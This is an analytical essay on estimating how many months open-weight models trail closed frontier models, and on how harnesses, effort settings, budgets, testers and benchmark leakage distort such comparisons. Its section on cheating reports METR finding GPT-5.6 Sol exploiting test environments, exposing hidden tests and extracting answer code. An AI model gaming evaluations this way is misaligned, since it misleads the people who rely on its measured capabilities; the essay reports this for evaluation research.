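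A lead expressed in months is also easier to act on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the same safeguards.

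Most published estimates in months are of the gap between closed and open-weight models. In the first half of 2026, that gap was also a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese.

### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. On several benchmarks, DeepSeek's R1 reached the same levels when it came out on 20 January 2025. The gap at those levels was therefore 4.3 months, but it isn't obvious whether that was the gap in September or the gap in January. *How far behind are open models?*, a study by the people who run a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, separates two questions:

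- The backward-looking question is how old the frontier is that the follower matches today. In January 2025, the answer was 4.3 months.
- The forward-looking question is when the follower will match today's frontier. In September 2024, the answer was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until January.

The forward-looking gap matters to anyone who needs time to prepare, but only the backward-looking gap can be measured now. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been available for 35 days, and no open-weight model had matched its ECI. The forward-looking gap was therefore at least 35 days, but the data didn't put an upper limit on it.

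Using only the catch-ups that have already happened to answer the forward-looking question gives too low a figure. Suppose a leader reaches five new levels in January, and the follower will match them after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The true average is six months, but someone who checks in August sees only the three fastest catch-ups and calculates an average of four. The backward-looking method avoids this bias by assigning each gap to the date the follower closed it.

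A forward-looking figure therefore has to be forecast. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight score rose from 146.5 on 1 December 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 151.6 on 20 April 2026 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6), or about 13 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points higher than Kimi K2.6. At that rate, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.5 Pro in mid-November 2026, nearly seven months after GPT-5.5 Pro's release. The forecast assumes a constant rate, estimated from two models whose uncertainty intervals are each about ten points wide.

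### Finding when the frontier pulled ahead

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI value on that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. The average lag was four months, and the average score lead was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

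A few of the published values show how the dating works, leaving the word "significantly" aside for the moment.

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 is better than GPT-5 but not as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Among these models, Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass Kimi K2.6's level, on 18 November, so the lag on 20 April was 5.0 months. One could also report the lag as 8.4 months, the age of GPT-5, which was the best closed model that Kimi K2.6 had beaten. Both figures are backward-looking and use the same data, so a lag in months is hard to interpret unless the source explains which date it counts from.

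The significance rule shortens the lag. Epoch AI refits the index on many random samples of the scores, and counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model ranks higher in at least 5% of the samples. Suppose Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 10% of the samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 3%. The frontier would then have moved significantly ahead of Kimi K2.6 only with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, and the lag on 20 April would be 2.4 months instead of 5.0.

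Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months instead of four if an open-weight model counted as caught up only when its estimated score exceeded that of the model it trailed. Dividing the score lead by the speed of progress also gives a lead in months. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that speed 8 points take about 6.5 months. Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

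| How the 8-point lead is converted | Months |
|---|---|
| Time since the frontier was not significantly better | 4 |
| Time since the frontier's estimate was not higher | 6 |
| 8 points divided by 14 to 15 points a year | 6.4 to 6.9 |
| Time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 8.5 |

Most of the difference between 4 and 6.5 months comes from the significance rule. Two months of progress is about 2.4 points, so on average the rule favors open-weight models by roughly that much. This suits someone who wants the shortest lag consistent with the data, such as a defender planning for a bad case. It is less suitable as a best estimate, because poorer data make the lag shorter. If every model had taken only a few tests, an open-weight model might beat the best closed model in 5% of samples by chance alone, and the rule would give a lag of zero. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model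 to win in 95% of samples, poorer data would make the lag longer. Reporting the results of both rules would show how uncertain the lag is.

The remaining half month or so may arise because dividing by an average speed assumes steady progress, while the frontier rises in steps, staying level until somebody releases a better model. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, the model's ECI was 149.9, just below GPT-5's 150.0. By the rule that compares estimates, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind, because GPT-5 had been ahead of that level since August. If its estimate had been 0.1 points higher, it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been 4.6 months, counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Under steady progress, a difference of 0.1 points would change the lag by only two or three days.

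Such jumps partly cancel out in an average over many releases, but only a handful of open-weight models set records between January and May, so a small change in the average is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI earlier estimated a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025 and describes the new gap as slightly larger.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on non-public benchmarks and because closed developers don't release all their best models. But gaps in the data could make the estimate too high. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April, but the model had no ECI value in the May data, so it couldn't have shortened the estimated lag even if it was better than Kimi K2.6.

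### Timing the same score on many benchmarks

The WeirdML group measured the lead on 17 separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. For most of them, it set thresholds five percentage points apart. The gap at each threshold is the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open-weight model first did. This produced about 110 gaps, which the group plotted by the open-weight model's release date and smoothed into a trend.

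Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight non-public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth was real. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks partly because developers of open-weight models train more for public tests.

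The figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because one release can close several gaps of different lengths. Suppose closed models pass 40% in January, 50% in April and 60% in July, and no open-weight model gets above 35% until one scores 62% in October. The new model closes gaps of nine, six and three months. The threshold method counts all three, which average six months, although the frontier the new model matches is only three months old.

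The study recorded a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize. A reader noticed that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored below Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. That suggests a lag of between six and seven months. The authors replied that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind, but that it had closed a gap that had existed for about ten months. Their method measures how long gaps last before open-weight models close them, which differs slightly from the age of the frontier those models match.

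The method also depends on knowing which model crossed each threshold first, but testers rarely run every model. For each threshold, the authors had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed it earlier and changed the gap significantly. If so, they left the threshold out. They overruled some of these judgements, each time to include a gap that Claude's judgement would have excluded.

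#### Who ran the tests

An audit in the study's appendix examines where the scores came from. Claude also wrote this part, and the authors edited it lightly. According to the audit, six of the 17 benchmarks each had a single independent tester that ran every model under comparable conditions. Three of these benchmarks are public: GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems, all run by Epoch AI. The other three are non-public: WeirdML, the reasoning test SimpleBench and METR's time horizons.

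Scores on four public benchmarks come largely from developers' reports or other people's submissions. Developers reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores themselves. The other seven benchmarks have more specific problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, every first crossing by an open-weight model came from results added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If those scores are too high, the gap on that benchmark looks shorter than it is.

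Some of the non-public benchmarks may instead favor closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its models' scores. To test closed models, ARC Prize has to send its questions to the developers' own services. Other companies host the open-weight models, so a leak would be more likely to help the closed ones. Both problems would make closed models cross a score threshold earlier and lengthen the measured gap. Calculating the gap only from WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons would avoid both problems but leave far less data.

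Another tester's results can't simply replace missing scores, because testers can get different scores for the same model. On ARC-AGI-2, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the official result was about 69%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 79% and 85%. A six-point difference is larger than the usual gap between thresholds, so switching testers could shift the date a model crosses a threshold by months.

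#### Biases that lengthen the gap

Luck also affects which group of models crosses a threshold first. Suppose a model's true success rate is 48%, and its measured score is typically off by three points. It has about a 25% chance of scoring at least 50%. If testers run four such models, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 69%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so luck tends to make the closed group cross earlier. The paper mentions this bias but doesn't correct for it.

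They also warn that errors in a host's setup can make an open-weight model perform slightly worse than it should. Testers with secret questions often avoid sending them to the Chinese developers and use other hosts, which promise not to keep the data. Setup errors would therefore lengthen the gap mainly on non-public benchmarks, and could explain part of the difference between the estimates of 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months.

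The paper speculates that the gap on real work is larger still, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

### Cyber tasks

An overall lag can hide differences between fields, and a defender against cyberattacks needs to know the lag in cyber capabilities. AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

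| Open-weight model | Comparable model on narrow tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Falls short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes from GLM-5.2's results that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than this suggests, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier in cyber tasks when it came out.

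AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Three months later, in October 2026, Epoch AI reached a similar figure with its separate index for cybersecurity. Its page *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap widened after July, because both the tests and the model had changed. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in September that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

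Some evaluations compare scores without giving a lag in months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Converting a wide score gap into months requires results for older closed models on the same test, which show when the frontier passed the follower's level.

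### Chinese models

The WeirdML group repeated its analysis with only the Chinese open-weight models. The results hardly changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the gap was notably larger without the American models, because Meta's were among the best open-weight models. The open-weight lag is therefore a usable estimate of China's lag only for the later period, and only while no closed Chinese model is better than the open ones. In Epoch AI's May data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus had an ECI of 149.1, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6's 151.6.

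CAISI compared the best publicly released American and Chinese models on a suite of benchmarks and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. IFP gives the same figure for the American lead. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a few weeks more than eight months before V4 Pro came out. V4 Pro was only five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so the choice of tests can change one model's lag by three months, which is nearly as long as the average lag Epoch AI reports.

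### When progress changes speed

A lag in months can shrink even if the gap in points stays the same. An 8-point gap is a lag of 6.6 months when scores rise by 14.5 points a year, but only 3.3 months when they rise twice as fast.

AI progress on cyber tasks may have sped up. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months.

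Suppose the doubling time was 8 months when open-weight models had the 6-to-10-month lag of 2025. They would then have been 0.75 to 1.25 doublings behind. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same distance takes 3.5 to 5.9 months to cover. AISI's later estimate of the lag was 4 to 7 months, so faster progress alone could explain the whole reduction. This calculation is rough because the February figure is a revised estimate for an overlapping period, not a measurement of a later one. Still, the shorter lag is poor evidence that open-weight models had gained on closed ones in capability.

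A sudden jump at the frontier lengthens the time a follower needs to catch up without changing its backward-looking lag. Suppose a follower matches the frontier of four months ago, and the leader then releases a model that is 10 points better than its last. The follower still matches the same earlier frontier, so its backward-looking lag stays at four months. But if it improves by 15 points a year, it will need eight months longer than before to reach the new frontier.

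Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made such a jump in April 2026. AISI reports that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends, and it counts their gains among the largest it has seen in cyber capability. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the narrow tasks is measured from models released in February, before that jump. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will make the same jump. The four-month figure is therefore a measure of a past gap, not of the time defenders have left to prepare for Mythos-level attacks.

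### Leads shorter than a release interval

Outsiders can date a capability only by the release of a model that has it, even if the developer finished the model months earlier. The time between releases therefore limits how small a lead they can detect.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's data to measure how often developers beat their own best scores. They covered eight developers and 20 benchmarks, counting the ECI as a benchmark. For each developer on each benchmark, they averaged the time between new best scores. The typical developer set a new best every 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the field, and every 3.3 months on the ECI. The median interval was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI and 3.6 for Google. Meta's was 4.8, partly because the data included fewer benchmarks for it.

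Suppose P and Q are equally good at every moment, and each releases its latest model every three months. P releases on 1 January and Q in the middle of March. Q's model contains ten more weeks of progress, so it passes P's. Then P releases again on 1 April and passes Q. If a lead is measured by how long the other developer takes to pass a model, P was two and a half months ahead in January and Q was two weeks ahead in March. Both apparent leads result only from the release dates.

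A single lead of less than about three months between two developers is therefore hard to distinguish from an effect of release timing. Repeated comparisons help, because if the developers were equal, the lead would keep switching between them. All the estimates above place open-weight models behind the best closed models. Timing can affect the measured size of that lag but is unlikely to account for all of it.

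Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), a question on a forecasting website, asks how large the American lead will be on 1 January 2027. In October 2025, after 101 people had made forecasts, the site's combined figures were as follows:

| Benchmark | Forecast American lead |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 2.4 months |
| FrontierMath | 2.9 months |
| Top capabilities benchmark | 3.1 months |

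All of these leads are about as long as one release interval, so whether one appears on a particular day may depend on which developers released a model in the weeks before. The forecasts are also old. They fit the three-month average that Epoch AI published in the same month, but most estimates from 2026 are longer. The question compares the United States with the rest of the world, not only with China, and Metaculus plans to settle it in June 2027.

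### Whether the gap moves in cycles

Even with steady progress on both sides, the measured lag grows by a day each day until an open-weight model sets a new record, and then it drops. By the simple rule of comparing ECI estimates, the lag was 8.4 months on 19 April 2026 and 5.0 months the next day, when Kimi K2.6 came out.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI and chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a longer cycle lies behind these movements. In their account, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead. Its competitors figure out how the new method works, copy it and close the gap, until the next breakthrough opens it again. The researchers distinguish an era of early scaling, an era of reasoning models that began with o1-preview, and an era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

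One study chose a separate set of benchmarks for each era, scaled the results on each benchmark so that the best was 100, and averaged them with equal weights. It then measured how long an open-weight model took to reach the score of a closed model from the start of the era.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
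| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

In the era of early scaling, Meta's Llama 2 was the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, scoring 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

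That conclusion depends on where the latest era starts. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is 44%, close to a halving. But GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of that model and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and starting the era there makes the fall only 29%. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the start of the era. Three eras also give only two changes between eras, which is very little evidence for a regular rate.

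The lag measured for R1 also depends heavily on the tests. The WeirdML group found that the January version of R1 matched o1-preview on several thresholds after 4.3 months. The January version was still 12 points short on the average that Cloutier and colleagues use, and only the May version closed the gap, after twice as long.

It makes sense to change the benchmarks with each era, since the old ones no longer separate the best models. But doing so also makes a cycle more likely to appear. The new benchmarks test the skill that the latest closed models have just improved, so the gap looks wide at the start of each era, even if it would hardly have moved on a broader set of tests. By this measure, the latest gap appeared to have closed completely by August 2026, because Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own work, which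 they attribute partly to the better products built around it and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

The other estimates don't settle whether there is a cycle, or even whether the gap has been growing or shrinking. The WeirdML group found that it had grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but AISI measured a narrower gap in cyber tasks than in 2025. If the cycle is real, all of these could be correct, since a lead measured just after a breakthrough will be longer than one measured after the followers have caught up. A scale that links tests from different eras, such as the ECI, could show whether the gap widened after o1-preview and again after Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's published averages can't show this, because one covers almost three years, long enough to hide a cycle, and the other covers only five months of a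 single era.

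## Scores obtained under unequal conditions

A benchmark usually sets only the questions. The testers decide what software surrounds the model, how long it may work and what counts as a success. Measuring a lead from two scores, whether in points or in months, assumes that these choices were the same for both models. If they differed, they can create a lead or hide one.

### The software around the model

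A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It supplies the prompts, carries out the model's actions, and determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. The harness hardly affects the result on a single exam question, but it can decide the result on a task with hundreds of steps.

Each task in ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal and the controls by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so a model can finish every level and still lose points for wasted moves.

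In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. To match its own products, OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

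The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But those scores come from different games as well as different harnesses. OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize scores leading models on an unpublished set. Neither score can be safely converted into the other. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder, yet under the official harness Sol scored higher on them than on the unpublished set.

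### Astra's lead over Opus 5

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

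ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) doesn't say which harness produced the model's 30.16% score. It was very probably the generic one, because ARC Prize said that summer that its official scores used no provider-specific settings. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "High" reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Astra's harness | Astra's effort | Astra | Opus 5 (High) | Astra's lead |
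|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | High | 54.8% | 30.2% | 24.6 points |
| Standard | Max | 62.7% | 30.2% | 32.5 points |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | 30.2% | 69.7 points |

The first row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, although two developers can mean different amounts of computing by "High". In the last row, Astra had help with its memory that Opus 5 probably didn't have, which exaggerates the lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports at Astra's launch, including The Next Web's own, made a similarly unequal comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% from the generic harness. That gives Astra a lead of 92 points over Sol, but the lead on the Standard harness is 55 points.

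A harness can change while keeping the same name. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). If a later model scores higher than one tested with the old prompt, the new wording may account for part of the gain.

### A bare model or a whole system

ARC Prize's original reason for using a generic harness was to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. The Decoder reports that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had evidently put their own knowledge of the first game into the software.

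Retained reasoning is different because it contains no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

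A generic harness can also favour one developer. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning takes away something they rely on. A model that writes good notes for itself would lose less. The size of the bias is hard to know without running both models with their earlier reasoning kept and with it deleted.

ARC Prize ran only Astra both ways, but other companies have tried Opus 5 with more elaborate software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that let Opus 5 search a log of its past moves and write and run its own scripts, and reports a score of 99.95%. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Both claims come from companies that promote such software. Strands' result also comes from 25 games, the number in the public set, so it isn't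 directly comparable with Astra's. Still, if the claims are roughly right, Astra had almost no lead over Opus 5 once both had good software.

This matters more for the time lead than for who is ahead today. Other developers can copy a way of managing context much faster than they can train a better model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, less than six weeks after Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. The table puts scores from different harnesses in one column, and Astra's 99.95% there matches its Provider Adapter result, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the catching up came from better models and how much from better software.

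### When a model cheats

The rule for scoring an answer can matter as much as the harness. METR's time horizons are an example. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. We can write the curve as

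p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A strong model's horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people an estimated eight hours or more. Cheating on some of those 31 can greatly change a model's horizon.

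In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

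| How METR treats cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Behind |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Apparently ahead |
| As success | Over 270 hours | | Apparently ahead |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving two honestly, failing three and cheating on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we discard those five attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule gives a rate above 50% and so puts the model's horizon beyond tasks of that length.

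Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule changes the result by about 18 months of progress, far more than the leads researchers usually report between developers.

METR doesn't call any of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval around 11.3 hours includes 16 hours, so Sol may not have been behind Mythos Preview even under the standard rule. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, so the 71-hour figure doesn't prove that Sol was ahead. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

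Counting cheating as failure probably understates what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting it as success overstates the skill the task was meant to test. METR's rule suits an employer, who needs the work done properly. Someone worried about cyberattacks, though, might count finding a hole in the test environment as a capability. METR also suspects that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the harness and the scoring rule can't be considered separately.

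Small leads in time horizon mean little even when no model cheats. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Models share some of these errors, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, but METR still sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A lead is also specific to the kind of work. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks.

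### Who runs the test

On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI's scores were about six points lower than ARC Prize's, although both used the same unpublished questions. The effect of this difference on a measured lead depends on whether the two models' scores come from the same tester.

| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from CAISI | 79% | 63% | 16 points |
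| Both from ARC Prize | 85% | 69% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.5 from CAISI, Opus 4.6 from ARC Prize | 79% | 69% | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 from ARC Prize, Opus 4.6 from CAISI | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

The testers agree almost exactly on the lead, because whatever lowered CAISI's scores lowered both models' scores by the same amount. Comparing one tester's score for one model with the other tester's score for the other makes the lead anything from 10 to 22 points. The figures in the ARC Prize row come from a reader who commented on *How far behind are open models?* and treated them as ARC Prize's official results. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists nearly identical figures as self-reported. Both descriptions can be right if the developers announced scores that ARC Prize had measured.

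The cause of the six-point difference is unclear. CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 at very high reasoning effort, so a low effort setting is unlikely to explain it. We also can't assume from only two models that the same correction would fit a third.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is one such third model. CAISI measured 46% for the version released in April, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). ARC Prize's results table gives 61.3% for a version from August. The new version may be much better, or part of the 15-point difference may come from the change of tester. One tester would have to run both versions to separate the two effects.

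Developers' tests tend to favor their own models. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. But outside testers are not always fully independent. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

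### How much the testers spend

A model that works longer on a problem usually does better and costs more. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but on the Provider Adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. How much extra effort helps therefore depends on the harness, and a comparison that holds only effort or only the harness constant may still be unfair.

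The effect of higher effort also depends on the benchmark. Going from High to Max effort raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its score on the easier ARC-AGI-1 unchanged. The same step raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by eight points on the Standard harness. Opus 5 has no Max result on ARC-AGI-3 but might have gained a similar amount, so Astra's 32.5-point lead there may be overstated.

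Spending limits create another bias. ARC Prize has a policy of capping runs at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that unfinished tasks count as wrong. When Opus 4.8's run on 55 games went over the cap, ARC Prize announced a firm limit per game. Divided evenly across 55 games, $10,000 is about $182 a game. But all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than $10,000, and its best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game if it also covered 55 games. A strict cap would have stopped some of those games early, so testers favour a model if they relax the cap for it but enforce it for another.

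Even when two models are tested on equal budgets, which one leads can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose model P solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task and 70% at $10, while model Q solves 65% at $1 and 66% at $10. Q leads at $1 and P leads at $10. Reporting scores at several budgets, rather than one, would show where the order changes.

### Questions that some developers have seen

A benchmark loses much of its value if a model has seen the answers. If a model can honestly solve a share p of the questions, and it has memorised the answers to a randomly leaked share l, its expected score is

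p + l(1 − p)

If 10% of a test's questions leak and models answer all of those correctly, a model that could otherwise solve 60% of the test scores 64%, while one that could otherwise solve 20% scores 28%. The weaker model gains twice as much because it would have failed twice as many of the leaked questions. A leak therefore narrows the leads between developers if it reaches all of them, but gives an advantage to any developer who alone receives it.

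ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-2's unpublished questions "semi-private" because it has to send them to developers' services. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of leakage. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, and it replaces the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between scores on the public and semi-private questions. Since developers can train on the public questions, a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. But the gap must also shrink as scores on both sets approach 100%, even without a leak, so it is least useful as a warning then.

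OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which is a more direct kind of exposure. It also tested o3 and o3-mini itself, separately from Epoch AI's tests. Because of this access, a small OpenAI lead on FrontierMath is weaker evidence than the same lead on a benchmark no developer can see, though access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The problems OpenAI can't see help test whether access to the others raised its model's score. Suppose an OpenAI model solves 60% of the accessible problems and 50% of the withheld ones, and a rival solves 50% and 45%. The accessible problems seem easier for both, but OpenAI's model leads by 10 points on them and by only 5 on the withheld ones. The extra 5 points could reflect OpenAI's access, or they could be chance if there are few withheld problems.

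A faulty host can lower an open-weight model's scores. Testers can check for faults by running public questions on several hosts and on the developer's own service, although they may miss a small loss. CAISI instead ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, so a commercial host's mistakes can't explain the model's low scores. CAISI could still have made its own mistakes.

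### Publishing the best result

A developer can create or hide a lead by choosing which accurate scores to publish. In CAISI's results, Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified, but by 16 on PortBench, CAISI's own software engineering test. A company that reported only the SWE-bench Verified result would make the models look nearly equal.

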